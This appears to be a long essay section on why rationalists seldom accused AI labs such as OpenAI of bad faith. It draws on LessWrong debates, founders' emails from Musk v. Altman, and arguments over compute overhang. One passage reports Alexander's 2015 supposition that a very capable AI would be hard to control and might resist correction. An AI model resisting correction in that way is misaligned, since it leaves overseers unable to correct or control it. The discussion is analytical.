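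Broken promises need different treatment, because breaking a promise nearly always benefits whoever breaks it. Companies have little reason to break a promise that is easy to keep, so a lab's broken promises will look self-serving even if the lab is unusually honourable. It is more informative to look at all the promises that became burdensome and count how many the lab kept anyway.

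## Whether rationalists defaulted to mistake theory about AI

Alexander's reader survey didn't cover AI companies. There is fairly good evidence that rationalists seldom publicly accused the frontier labs of bad faith. It is much harder to tell why, since someone can privately think a chief executive is a liar and still have reasons to keep quiet.

### "We're all in this together"

A LessWrong post with the message "We're all in this together" states the default most plainly. Its author argued that AI is an exception to history's apparent lesson that power, economics and politics decide the future. In the author's view, the outcome depends almost entirely on which of two engineering problems people solve first. Everyone dies if they learn how to build a superintelligent AI before they learn how to build an aligned one, and everyone gets utopia if they learn in the opposite order. The head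 of OpenAI would die like everyone else or get much the same utopia, so wealth and position are useless except for influencing which problem gets solved first. On this view, anyone who speeds up work on the wrong problem is harming themselves too, so they must be confused, and the remedy is to explain this to them.

This is almost pure mistake theory, and the persuasion test can check it. If the argument is right, lab leaders who come to accept the danger should stop. The argument works only if there are just two outcomes and one utopia is about as good as another. An early commenter agreed that everyone could cooperate on a ban, since nobody wants to die, but doubted that they could cooperate on building the AI. An aligned AI does what its makers intend, and the commenter thought most people's utopias would be hellish for most other people. A lab leader could also accept the whole post and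 keep building because they expect a rival to build the same thing anyway.

A single post is weak evidence about a community. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and co-founded MIRI, gave better evidence in a remark to a semi-private group, which Critch (2021) quoted with permission in *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot*. Yudkowsky recalled that people working on alignment had a vague sense of common purpose before Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI in 2015, got involved. He called it "a fragile equilibrium" and said he had to fight for it every time somebody sniffed and asked whom a friendly AI would be friendly to. He partly blamed Musk for smashing it, though he allowed that someone much weaker might have done the same.

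Rationalists' default to mistake theory about AI was at least partly a deliberate policy. Yudkowsky knew that asking who would control AI could split the field, and he tried to keep the question from taking over. Someone who simply believed that everyone's interests coincide would not have needed to do that.

### Critch's blind spot

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, wanted people to pay more attention to situations in which many people with different aims use many powerful AI systems. He found it much harder to interest LessWrong's readers in this than to interest morally serious AI researchers who had no ties to the community. Some readers told him privately that the community reasoned so carefully that any subject it ignored probably didn't matter. Critch thought the community had become biased against thinking about power.

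Critch proposed several causes, starting with deliberate silence. MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, once accounted for a significant share of all public discussion of advanced AI. People in its circle worried that if they talked about whose values an AI would serve, companies and governments would start competing to make sure it served theirs. Critch had sometimes kept quiet for this reason. By 2021 companies and governments were competing anyway, so he thought silence no longer served a purpose.

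Bad experiences also played a part. When Critch was a graduate student, between about 2010 and 2013, he would tell people that AI might threaten humanity's existence, and they would ask who gets to decide how safe it should be. They nearly always changed the subject by asking this, so he learned to resist people who raised it. Around 2015 he decided that conflicts between groups would affect the risk of extinction after all. When he told other people who were worried about extinction, they resisted him in the same way.

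Yudkowsky's essay *Politics is the Mind-Killer* warns that people "go funny in the head" when they talk about politics. Critch counted 32 well-received LessWrong posts that cited it. He thought that readers who distrusted themselves might ignore politics, though the essay doesn't tell them to, and would then get worse at it from lack of practice. The community would also tend to attract people who already disliked the subject. At least five people whose thinking he respected had told him they found it hard to think about topics on which their friends or colleagues disagreed with them.

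Critch also blamed a habit left over from MIRI's early research. Its 2015 agenda covered one AI serving one person or group, the simplest case and so a sensible place to start. At the time, prominent researchers dismissed the whole subject. Andrew Ng, for example, compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Critch suspected that MIRI's supporters had defended the simple case so loyally that they failed to move on from it. Finally, people tend to deny that a problem exists until somebody can describe a solution. Outsiders had done this to MIRI for years, and Critch thought the community was now doing it to him.

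Much of this was personal experience or speculation, and Critch labelled it as such. His count of posts shows that the essay was popular, but not how it affected readers. One commenter offered a more mundane explanation, that researchers everywhere study simple cases first because they are easier. Another thought the argument decent but advised Critch to write "bargaining dynamics" instead of "power dynamics", because many readers would see the word "power" and dismiss the post without reading the details. The commenter thought they would be right to do so. This advice is at least as good evidence for Critch's view as his count of posts.

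A third commenter used Alexander's own terms, writing that rationalists and effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good) lean very strongly toward mistake theory. The commenter suspected that both theories are emotional defences, which let mistake theorists avoid facing the fact that they can't reason with some people, and conflict theorists the fact that the people who hurt them often have understandable reasons. If so, mistake theorists will resist the idea that power matters, since it would mean that talking can't end some conflicts.

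### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, replied that Critch had conflated two activities. One is thinking about how conflict works and how it stops people from getting things they all want. The other is working out how to shift the balance of power, and acting on it.

Christiano thought rationalists and effective altruists did an unusual amount of work on interactions between AIs. He estimated that fewer than 2% of the papers at NeurIPS 2020, a leading machine learning conference, dealt with this subject. Among rationalists and effective altruists he put the share at 10% to 20%, including work on game theory between AIs, bargaining, and ways for one organisation to assure another that its AI is safe. He thought they were also nearly as interested in governing AI as in the technical side of alignment. They did all this even though many of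 them expected a single AI to dominate, which would leave less to bargain over.

He agreed that the community spent less time trying to shift power. He himself had deliberately chosen to look for outcomes that benefit everyone, and especially to reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe that nobody wants. He sympathised with both activities but thought altruists could do more good with additional work on finding such outcomes than on shifting power.

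Critch thought this was the wrong comparison. The community did think about these questions more than the average AI researcher, but he thought the future would be shaped by the people most skilled at shifting power, and the community lagged far behind them. He believed most rationalists looked down on such skills. In his account, people who fear manipulation avoid acting on what they know about power, and eventually stop thinking about how power works. He made an exception for Christiano, who he knew thought about bargaining.

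Christiano answered that nearly all of Critch's causes explained a reluctance to do politics rather than a failure to understand it. He said LessWrong users cited the mind-killer essay against people starting political fights, seldom against people predicting them. He argued that Yudkowsky had objected to Musk changing which group would get power, not to people studying power struggles. Christiano also worried about the heavy social pressure he found outside the community to turn any conversation about alignment into one about who should be in charge. He wanted to protect alignment as a separate project that might need a lot of investment.

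He said the percentages were guesses, but if they are even roughly right, the community must have known about conflict and had the ideas it needed to treat OpenAI as a self-interested player. Papers about bargaining between hypothetical AIs don't show whether it applied those ideas to people it knew. Looking for deals that benefit everyone also requires finding out whether the other side wants one.

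### An assumption inside alignment theory

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, trace the habit to alignment theory. They argue that much of it rests on an unstated assumption that rational people with enough time and information would eventually agree about ethics. Their main example is coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should aim for what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. This proposal treats present disagreements as errors to filter out. Leibo and his co-authors, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, would rather treat disagreement as permanent and rely on courts, legislatures and social norms to let people live together. They accept that it is healthy for individuals to believe that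 a good argument can change minds, but warn that a field with this outlook will propose policies that are naive about power.

Readers objected that most alignment researchers worry about an AI killing everyone, which has little to do with fine points of ethics, and also believe that an extremely intelligent AI can have any goal. Someone who believes that doesn't expect intelligence to produce agreement. Yudkowsky also took conflict into account. As a commenter on Critch's post noted, one stated aim of his proposal was to avoid giving people a motive to fight over how the AI was set up. Someone could also expect all of humanity to agree after ideal reflection and still distrust what Sam Altman says now. The objection of Leibo and colleagues is more relevant to which institutions the community neglected than to how it judged particular companies.

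### The case for staying friendly

In August 2022 Alexander considered whether to be deliberately hostile to AI companies. His essay *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, also released on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), compares the AI field to an imaginary "fossil fuel community" in which Exxon and Greenpeace go to the same parties. Two of the biggest safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI, the two companies doing most to make AI more powerful. Many safety researchers believed the best hope was to delay superintelligent AI, yet they were friends with the people building it.

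The hostile plan ruled out anything violent or illegal. Safety researchers might show mild disapproval when a friend took a job making AI more capable, instead of admiring the project. They might also campaign for regulation. Even clumsy regulation could help, since European rules on genetically modified crops and American rules on nuclear power had effectively stopped those industries.

*Let's think about slowing down AI*, which Katja Grace wrote for AI Impacts that December, summarises Alexander's reasons for doubting the plan. Campaigners in the United States would mostly slow down American companies, and developers elsewhere would win the race. On a smaller scale, criticism would discourage the friendliest and most careful companies, because they are the ones that care what safety researchers think, and the reckless ones would win.

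This argument requires only that some labs care more than others about their reputation among safety researchers, not that any of them are honest, so a committed conflict theorist could accept it and keep quiet for purely tactical reasons. But if nobody criticises any lab, a reckless lab can call itself careful without consequence, and after a while the critics won't know which labs they are supposed to be sparing. Keeping quiet is also a very comfortable conclusion for people whose friends work at the labs. Grace thought the idea of slowing AI deserved much more attention, and found her part of the community's lack of interest in it notable and misjudged.

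Some of the friendliness came from real agreement. *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a reply to Alexander from AI Impacts, observed that safety researchers and AI developers are much closer in philosophy than environmentalists and oil companies. Safety researchers and developers both want a technological utopia and think AI is the best tool for reaching it, whereas Greenpeace doesn't see better coal as a way to save the world.

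Others thought it was mere tribalism. *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working in the AGI industry* complains that rationalists still see lab employees as "in our tribe" because they share traits that rationalists prize, such as high intelligence and openness. The employees may also be their housemates or old school friends. It calls on the community to denounce them as traitors to the human species. This fits bosun_of_industry's remark that people see mistakes inside their own group and conflicts outside it. If tribalism is the explanation, rationalists should have been much less charitable to accelerationists than to Anthropic.

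### Ngo's charge

Richard Ngo, who had defended conflict theory in 2018, made the most serious accusation. In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) argues that alignment researchers did a great deal to advance AI's capabilities while believing, or claiming, that they were making it safer. He had worked on safety at DeepMind from 2018 and then at OpenAI from 2021, so he was accusing two former employers and himself.

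He describes failures by individuals and by the group. Individual researchers justified their work by comparing its effect with what would have happened without it. For example, they might say that a project would speed up alignment more than it sped up AI in general, or that somebody else would do it anyway. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so researchers could concentrate on the possibilities that suited them. At the group level, safety researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all helped build early chatbots, and those who said that somebody else would do it were often talking about one another.

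According to Ngo, the community should have established openly who was engaged in motivated reasoning and who was simply lying, but "extreme fear of publicly criticizing powerful people", together with strong norms of charity and mistake theory, kept it from doing so. He thinks the community gave Altman, and to a lesser extent Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the benefit of the doubt for many years. Because those norms had turned out so badly, he partly set them aside and stopped treating people's stated motives as authoritative. He still considers alignment researchers more earnest about their effect on the world than any other community of similar size, so he thinks they are worth holding to account.

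Ngo found very few discussions from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 that challenged the AI companies. When he reread one of them, by Adam Shimi, he found that he had strongly downvoted it. He thinks he did so because he was afraid that the alignment community would alienate OpenAI. This is evidence that people suppressed criticism, but it is poor evidence for mistake theory, because someone who downvotes a post to avoid upsetting a powerful company already understands that power is involved.

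An exchange from the previous year fits the charity explanation better. In *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, Ngo (2025) had written that Musk wanted his company xAI to build an AI that would seek the truth as far as possible and decentralise control over information. A reader asked how Ngo could fail to see that Musk was lying, and cited reports that xAI's chatbot had suppressed criticism of Musk. Ngo first disputed the inference, but later conceded that he should have distinguished Musk's platform from what he thought Musk really wanted, which was closer to supporting decentralisation until Musk could centralise power himself. Ngo thought even that was probably a little too cynical. He had published a defence of conflict theory, so if he could make this slip, the habit must be easy to fall into. It wasn't universal, though. In the same thread, Oliver Habryka, who runs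 LessWrong, offered an even bet that within a year Musk would clearly endorse censoring criticism of himself or the Trump administration.

Dropping the charity norm has its own dangers. For example, Ngo's 2026 post originally said that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back even OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, which showed that language models improve predictably as they get larger and train on more data. Commenters replied that OpenAI had withheld the paper for about six months, and one had heard that Amodei opposed publishing it at all. Ngo withdrew the claim, explaining that he had no inside information and had inferred Amodei's attitude from his position as the senior author.

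### Kulveit on incentives and credit

Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, agreed with much of the diagnosis but thought Ngo was asking for something few people could sustain. He first argued that nobody gets credit for steps they don't take. At a retreat in early 2023, his group discussed several ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write out their thoughts. The group published none of these ideas and worked on theory instead. Kulveit thought it might have become larger, richer and better known if it had pursued them. It had trouble keeping staff and raising money, although its funding improved in 2026.

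The same problem affects how the community recognises integrity. Ngo had praised Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and publicly warned about its conduct. Kulveit argued that a wiser Kokotajlo might never have joined OpenAI, and that hardly anyone would then have heard of him. Kulveit added that Ngo's own writing received some of its attention because he had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI.

Kulveit also doubts that people keep their desires and beliefs separate, which bears directly on the distinction between mistakes and conflicts. Hardly anyone at a lab thinks, "I will help kill everyone for a pile of money." Instead, people's beliefs drift until the profitable thing seems harmless or even helpful. Intelligence doesn't protect them, because clever people produce cleverer justifications. Asking them about their motives doesn't help, because they sincerely believe the reasons they give. Like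 a mechanism designer, Kulveit would rather change the incentives than ask people to keep sacrificing themselves.

One commenter objected that Kulveit's point was missing a mood. The commenter said they could probably earn ten times as much by working on AI capabilities, but would rather not die. On this view, someone who keeps the danger in mind doesn't feel that turning down the job is a noble sacrifice. Kulveit accepted that some people can think this way and guessed that he knew tens of them.

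Ngo replied that he didn't need most people to behave like this. He argued that a few leaders who did it well would make it easier for others, and that a smaller community that gave credit for restraint would achieve more in the long run than a larger one that chased money and prestige. He conceded that his own history should make readers more sceptical of him, and that the writer Ben Hoffman's experience was evidence for Kulveit's view, because Hoffman had been making similar criticisms for years and the wider community had barely noticed.

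Participants disagreed about whether working at an AI lab helps someone's reputation. One thought that early lab employees got far more respect and more invitations to speak than MIRI's researchers. Habryka said that in his circle, having worked at a lab, especially on capabilities, was a pretty big mark against someone. Another commenter suggested that both were right, because people close to MIRI and LessWrong disapprove of the labs, while the larger professional world of effective altruism sees lab employees as experts with money.

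Ngo also proposed reversing the default. When people defend their work by appealing to alternatives that nobody can check, he wants the community to assume they are rationalising, unless they have shown enough integrity to be trusted to blow the whistle on their own employer. A commenter preferred to let people do their best with such arguments, even if some deceived themselves, because strict enforcement would demand too much conformity and rule out too many good plans. The proposal would also put the burden of proof on anybody whose work has effects that are hard to measure, including most people in AI safety.

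### The rival explanations

A community that rarely accuses the labs might be charitable, but it might also be protecting its members' income. By 2026 the labs employed many rationalists, and Ngo admits that he joined OpenAI in large part for prestige and proximity to power.

Fear is another possible explanation, and it needn't involve the community's norms. A former member of DeepMind's communications staff, commenting on *What just happened?*, recalled that in about 2018 the company guided researchers to answer questions about AI's existential risk by calling such talk unhelpful alarmism from science fiction. Staff lobbied internally for months before the company became less hostile to acknowledging the risk in public. The commenter blamed middle managers rather than DeepMind's leaders, and was still too wary to say much about DeepMind's attitude to other labs. Outsiders would have heard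 only the approved answers, and could easily have taken them for the researchers' honest opinions.

Others hoped to influence the labs from within, or to stay on good terms with those who could. Alexander reasoned similarly in 2022, and Ngo remembers feeling the same way when he downvoted Shimi.

People can also stay silent on principle. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, told Ngo that he avoids publicly denouncing or cheering for any group because he wants readers to take his words at face value, not as moves in a power struggle. He thinks people are too easily drawn into such disputes and overrate their importance. His policy may help honest discussion, but it also suits his employer.

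Finally, much of the disagreement may be real. One of Ngo's critics argued that motivated reasoning explains less than he thinks, because alignment is a poorly understood field in which people start from very different assumptions. People who expect AI systems to do most of the alignment research will be less troubled by making them more capable, as will people who care more about how good the future is if humanity survives than about raising the odds of survival. On this account, people helped the labs because they thought the labs were doing roughly the right thing, not because they were charitable or cowardly.

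Each explanation leads to different expectations about how people behave.

| Why rationalists didn't accuse the labs | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Charity | They give strangers and opponents the same benefit of the doubt, and say the same things in private |
| Loyalty to their own group | They excuse friends at the labs but readily accuse outsiders |
| Money or status | Those who depend least on the labs speak most freely |
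| Fear | They are much harsher in private than in public |
| Hope of influence | They press the labs privately, and go public when that fails |
| Honest agreement | They can say what would change their minds, and do change them when it happens |

People who leave a lab are useful witnesses, but they lose a salary, any influence over colleagues and some of their fear of managers all at once, so any of three rows in the table could explain why they speak more frankly afterwards. It may also be that none of the three applies, if the person left because they had learned something. Former employees who still own shares in the company keep more of their interest in its success. The most informative statements are those that people made while they still had something to lose, and private messages that later became public.

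## How rationalists read OpenAI, 2015 to 2022

OpenAI is a good case for comparing what rationalists believed about a lab with what its leaders told one another. Rationalists were writing about it within a week of its launch, and a lawsuit that Elon Musk first brought in 2024 has since made many of the founders' private messages public. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the jury found only that Musk had sued too late, so the suit didn't decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose.

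### The promise of openness

Musk, Altman and several others launched OpenAI as a non-profit on 11 December 2015. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the launch statement, which promised research free of any need to make money and said that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". According to MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), the backers included Peter Thiel, who also donated to MIRI.

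In an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, Altman said everything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone, leaving out the word "safely". Levy asked whether this would help a Dr. Evil. Altman answered that because most people are good, many AIs held by many people would stop the occasional bad actor. He was more afraid of a single, vastly more powerful AI that went wrong with nothing to counteract it.

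Altman had given Musk a different reason that May, before OpenAI was founded. In an email collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first".

### Alexander's reply

Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) appeared on Slate Star Codex six days after OpenAI's launch. It opens with an invented history in which worried elites of the 1920s try to stop any one country from monopolising the atomic bomb. They design a bomb that anybody can build from Model T parts and send the instructions to every household. But a bomb with a small flaw blows up the whole hemisphere, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed.

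The essay then describes a race between Dr. Good, who will test an AI until he is sure it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral saves time by skipping the tests, so he wins if they start even. Dr. Good can win only if the best researchers join him and give him a lead. If he publishes everything he learns, Dr. Amoral can download it, catch up, and switch on the AI while Dr. Good is still testing.

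Alexander's argument depended on two assumptions. The first was a hard takeoff, in which AI goes from far below human ability to far above it, perhaps within a month, too quickly for anyone to react. The second was that a very capable AI would be hard to control and might resist correction. He accepted that if progress was slow and AI followed instructions, people would have to worry about who controlled it, and OpenAI's plan would make the most sense.

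He didn't think that worry was very serious, though. He considered the ways a few people might benefit too much from AI and found none comparable to extinction. He noted that competitors had outflanked Microsoft and that governments could break up or regulate a monopoly, and he thought even Google taking over the world would be tolerable by comparison. Critch's later complaint that the community had a blind spot about power fits this passage well.

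At the end Alexander asked why people who had read the same books as he had would do something so dangerous. His biggest hope was that they knew something he didn't, and his second was that they had made a simple error, because people like them correct their errors. He feared that careless teams were already moving so fast that OpenAI was a desperate gamble to keep up with them. He allowed for his own ignorance, the founders' error, and a general failure to cooperate, but not for the founders wanting money or control.

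### What the founders made of it

The founders of OpenAI faced something close to the persuasion test on 2 January 2016. *Steve Jobs and hiring* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) reproduces the emails in which Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay and warned him that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, summarised the essay accurately for Musk, then wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was fine not to share the science. He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup", copying in Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder.

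So Alexander was arguing against a belief that the founders either didn't hold or gave up within about two weeks; the emails don't show which. His argument made no difference to what they did next, because in the short term they were sharing research to attract researchers, and he had said nothing about recruitment. Someone could sincerely think that publishing early work was harmless and helped to hire careful people, but that isn't the reason Musk and Altman had given Levy. In 2024 OpenAI quoted the email in its public defence against Musk, but ended the quotation just before the clause about recruitment.

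The founders were also thinking hard about who would control AI, the subject rationalists were trying to keep out of the conversation. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes Musk writing in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". The following year, Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that it was a bad idea to create a structure in which he could become a dictator if he chose to. Hassabis also had an interest, since he was asking a new rival to change its strategy.

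### A grant and a board seat

In March 2017 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy recommended giving OpenAI $30 million over three years. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money. It reasoned that if AI that could transform society arrived within about 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than any group working only on safety, so a close relationship with it was worth paying for.

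Open Philanthropy listed Alexander's essay among its sources. The foundation had disagreed with OpenAI's emphasis on distributing AI broadly, but OpenAI had since accepted, in published material, a case for keeping some breakthroughs secret, and the foundation was "no longer aware of any clear disagreements". It took this as a sign of shared values. Sutskever's email suggests that a plan to become less open over time had already been in place for more than a year. Such a plan would suit a company with secrets to protect as well as one worried about safety.

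Open Philanthropy relied largely on its technical advisers when it judged that OpenAI and DeepMind were the two labs that best fitted its criteria. Two of those advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI. They also lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties, and they don't show that anyone acted in bad faith, but they do mean that the people best placed to warn the foundation about OpenAI were OpenAI's own staff and friends.

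A board seat is a form of power, so the grant wasn't a pure case of mistake theory. But it was only one seat, and Karnofsky planned to use it to encourage alignment research, policy analysis and good basic science. The seat's value also depended on OpenAI continuing to need that kind of donor. OpenAI says it discovered during 2017 that it would need far more computing power than it had imagined. In July Sutskever estimated that artificial general intelligence would take less than $10 billion in hardware. The grant was 0.3% of that figure, and anyone who could supply the rest would have much more influence.

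Critics have since asked whether the $30 million grant made OpenAI possible. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a commenter who had reviewed the correspondence and spoken to Karnofsky thought there was effectively no chance that it had. Without the grant, the commenter argued, OpenAI would probably have run short of money sooner and created its for-profit arm earlier. Another commenter objected that extra money buys extra chances of success, comparing research to paying $1 million a time to draw balls from an urn, with perhaps a 1% chance each time of a breakthrough that attracts investors. On those numbers, if OpenAI could otherwise spend only $100 million, the grant raised its chance of a breakthrough from about 63% to 73%. If it could really have drawn on the $1 billion its first backers had talked of, a breakthrough was already almost certain and the grant made almost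 no difference.

### Hoffman's puzzle

Ben Hoffman took the grant as a sign that something had gone badly wrong. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017), he argued that OpenAI did harm whether or not its research led toward superintelligence. If it did lead there, OpenAI had given DeepMind a serious competitor. A lab with a comfortable lead can stop to check its work, but one with a rival close behind may skip steps, and each lab will trust itself more than the other. Publishing the results would bring in more competitors, some less careful. If the research didn't lead toward superintelligence, OpenAI was drawing money, talent and attention away from groups like MIRI that were working on the real problem. Hoffman noted that the $30 million was more than Open Philanthropy's recent grants to MIRI and three other safety organisations combined.

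He had discussed OpenAI with many people who worried about AI risk. They often made the best case they could for it, but he hadn't found anyone who personally thought that OpenAI as conceived was a good idea. This illustrates how the principle of charity can fail, since a project looks as if it has defenders when people repeat arguments for it that they don't believe.

Even so, Hoffman didn't accuse anyone of greed. He wrote that good people had tried to spend money on a problem and had somehow made it worse, which he called very puzzling. He admired Christiano, a former housemate, as a careful thinker about safety.

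Much of the early discussion in the comments was about how AI researchers saw the rationalists. One commenter knew somebody in a top machine learning group who worried less about superintelligence than about rationalists murdering him. An anonymous programmer reported death threats from the site's users. When another commenter demanded names and evidence, the programmer refused because he didn't want to draw more attention to himself. Others insisted that plenty of researchers took the risk from superintelligence seriously. Commenters largely neglected the question of whether OpenAI was a good idea. The exchange suggests that people might also avoid criticising a lab because they fear what an unstable reader might do with the criticism.

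### The question of 2020

In August 2020 Adam Shimi asked LessWrong whether OpenAI was increasing the existential risk from AI. Friends had been asking him this since OpenAI released GPT-3, a much larger language model than its predecessors, and he could find only one earlier post on the subject, from three years before. After a discussion in the comments, he reworded the question to ask whether OpenAI's work would *unintentionally* increase the risk, and explained that the new version assumed the company's intentions were good. The rewording made the discussion calmer, but it also excluded bad intentions as a possible answer.

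The most thorough answer came from Vaniver, a user who had once worked at MIRI, and much of it explained why people found this hard to discuss in public. People talk both to find out what is true and to coordinate what to do, and these two aims interfere with each other. Someone who thinks OpenAI is dangerous and wants it to change may choose words to persuade its staff rather than to settle the question. The people who know most are close to the company and have the most reason to be careful about what they say. Naming three researchers who are raising the risk is also much more awkward than naming three who are lowering it.

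A lab's total effect was also hard to predict. If DeepMind's work was harmful but provoked Musk into founding a lab that eventually built safe AI, DeepMind's total effect was good. OpenAI did many different things, so Vaniver preferred to judge them one at a time. He thought it had improved by becoming less open and had a larger share of its staff working on risk than DeepMind did. He also thought people who took safety seriously should consider working at OpenAI.

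Another respondent was more worried, because OpenAI seemed to be trying to reach general intelligence as fast as possible, and that alone was a reason to expect harm. But the respondent had felt cooperative toward OpenAI because it had been cautious about releasing models and had capped investors' returns when it set up a for-profit company in 2019. Both looked like sacrifices of its short-term interest for the good of humanity. This is a sensible way to judge a company, since a sacrifice is better evidence of its motives than a statement, but it works only if the company actually gave something up.

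The trial record casts doubt on how much the cap constrained Microsoft. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes a filing by Musk's lawyers, according to which Microsoft could earn up to 2,000% on its first $1 billion. Microsoft's chief financial officer wrote internally that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and was not "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". According to the same filing, OpenAI agreed, at Microsoft's request, to leave the 2,000% figure out of its announcement. A LessWrong reader in 2020 could know that a cap existed but would have struggled to find out that Microsoft considered it only a minor constraint.

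### Hilton's defence

Jacob Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI, posted a defence of the company on LessWrong in 2022. Altman and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had reviewed a draft, though Hilton said the views were his own. He conceded that most of OpenAI's researchers worked on making AI more capable, with roughly 100 on capabilities, 30 on alignment and 15 on policy. He denied that its leaders dismissed existential risk or were unaware of the dangers of a race. In its charter, for instance, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful rival that came close to building general intelligence first.

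Hilton also said that, in his personal opinion, OpenAI's leaders cared about existential risk and disagreed with alignment researchers largely about facts, such as how suddenly AI would improve and how well experiments on current models would carry over to later ones. He expected the leaders to change their minds if the evidence was clear enough, which amounts to predicting that OpenAI would pass the persuasion test.

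Many readers didn't believe Hilton's post. One complained that several of the misconceptions it corrected were ones hardly anybody held. Critics knew that OpenAI was aware of race dynamics, this commenter said, but objected that it made them worse anyway. Another compared OpenAI to a school that plans to have its pupils jump off a skyscraper and reassures a worried pupil that they will all wear hard hats. A third rewrote the post as a defence of the cigarette company Philip Morris, withdrew the parody for fear of seeming too aggressive, and restored it after encouragement from others. By 2022, some rationalists were openly treating OpenAI as a company with commercial motives, although they still worried about seeming rude.

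Hilton has since come to accept much of this. In May 2024, more than a year after leaving OpenAI, he wrote that his individual points had held up, except for his opinions that the leaders cared about existential risk and that the disagreements were largely about facts. He was now less sure what the leaders had believed or cared about. In March 2026 he added a warning that OpenAI and its leaders had a strong tendency to make misleading statements "designed to obscure the truth". His change of mind is stronger evidence than an outsider's suspicion would be, because he had worked there and had good reason to defend his earlier judgement.

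### The overhang argument

One factual dispute was whether building AI faster could make it safer. The argument that it could starts from computing power. Suppose, as an invented example, that the world's stock of suitable chips doubles every year whatever the AI labs do.

1. If the labs always use all the chips they can get, the computing power behind the best model doubles each year, and people see each step coming.
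2. If the labs pause for four years, the chips keep accumulating. At the end there are 16 times as many.
3. Sooner or later somebody uses them all. AI then makes in one jump the progress that would otherwise have taken four years.
4. Society and safety researchers can adapt to four small steps more easily than to one big one, so it is better not to pause.

The unused chips are the overhang. The same reasoning applies to anything else a lab might leave unused, such as better algorithms or investors' money. One answer to Shimi's question in 2020 said that models nobody had yet scaled up were like uranium, which OpenAI was refining in microgram quantities. On this view, the worst outcome would be to solve every hard problem first and leave only the trivial step of making the model bigger.

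The argument depends on the assumption that the labs' own work doesn't affect the supply of chips. If impressive products attract so much investment that the stock triples each year instead of doubling, then after four years there will be 81 times as many chips as at the start, about five times as many as with the pause. Progress will have been gradual, but the world will be in far more danger and will have had no extra time to prepare.

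Christiano, who had left OpenAI by then, discussed this in the comments on Hilton's post. He recalled that the hardware overhang was a fairly common argument at early OpenAI, and he thought the effect had been real. He guessed that it mattered more than the extra work safety researchers could have done if AI had progressed more slowly five years earlier. But he thought other downsides mattered even more, including the loss of time in which the safety community could have grown. In his view, OpenAI had sped AI up without adequately considering the downsides.

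Ngo is harsher in *What just happened?*, which traces the idea to a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. It was only a background consideration there, but Ngo says people later turned it into a reason to make rapid progress. They would choose whichever part of AI they wanted to speed up and assume that something else would hold progress back. Christiano himself had used the argument to defend more investment in AI agents and the training of models on human feedback. If each researcher does this for a different part, nothing is left to hold progress back. The last plausible constraint was the difficulty of making more chips, but by 2025 AI investment accounted for 39% of American economic growth over nine months. Ngo concedes that nobody can refute the argument outright, because one can always imagine a world in which waiting would have turned out worse.

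Ngo also remembers Altman arguing in person, in 2022 or 2023, that faster progress in algorithms would help relieve a compute overhang. Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time or had recently left, says he flinched away from the thought that he might have to stop believing what Altman told him. He says that Altman projects great sincerity, and that Altman's obvious enthusiasm makes it easy to explain away discrepancies. When Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums to build chip factories, he concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives, because the plan contradicted the argument more completely than Ngo had been able to imagine.

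This is one man's memory of a conversation, although Altman made the same case in writing. Altman may also have changed his mind, or have wanted the factories for reasons he thought outweighed the danger. But if the argument had guided his decisions, it should have made him hesitate over the factories too. It seems to have influenced him only while it supported what OpenAI wanted to do anyway, so an alignment researcher who refuted it in 2022 would probably not have slowed the company down.

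### From human feedback to ChatGPT

Safety research also helped create OpenAI's most successful product. Around 2018, Christiano and others were looking for ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They began with a simpler method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training then pushes the first model toward answers that the second scores highly. The researchers tried this in toy environments and then on language models, which led to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that was much better at following instructions.

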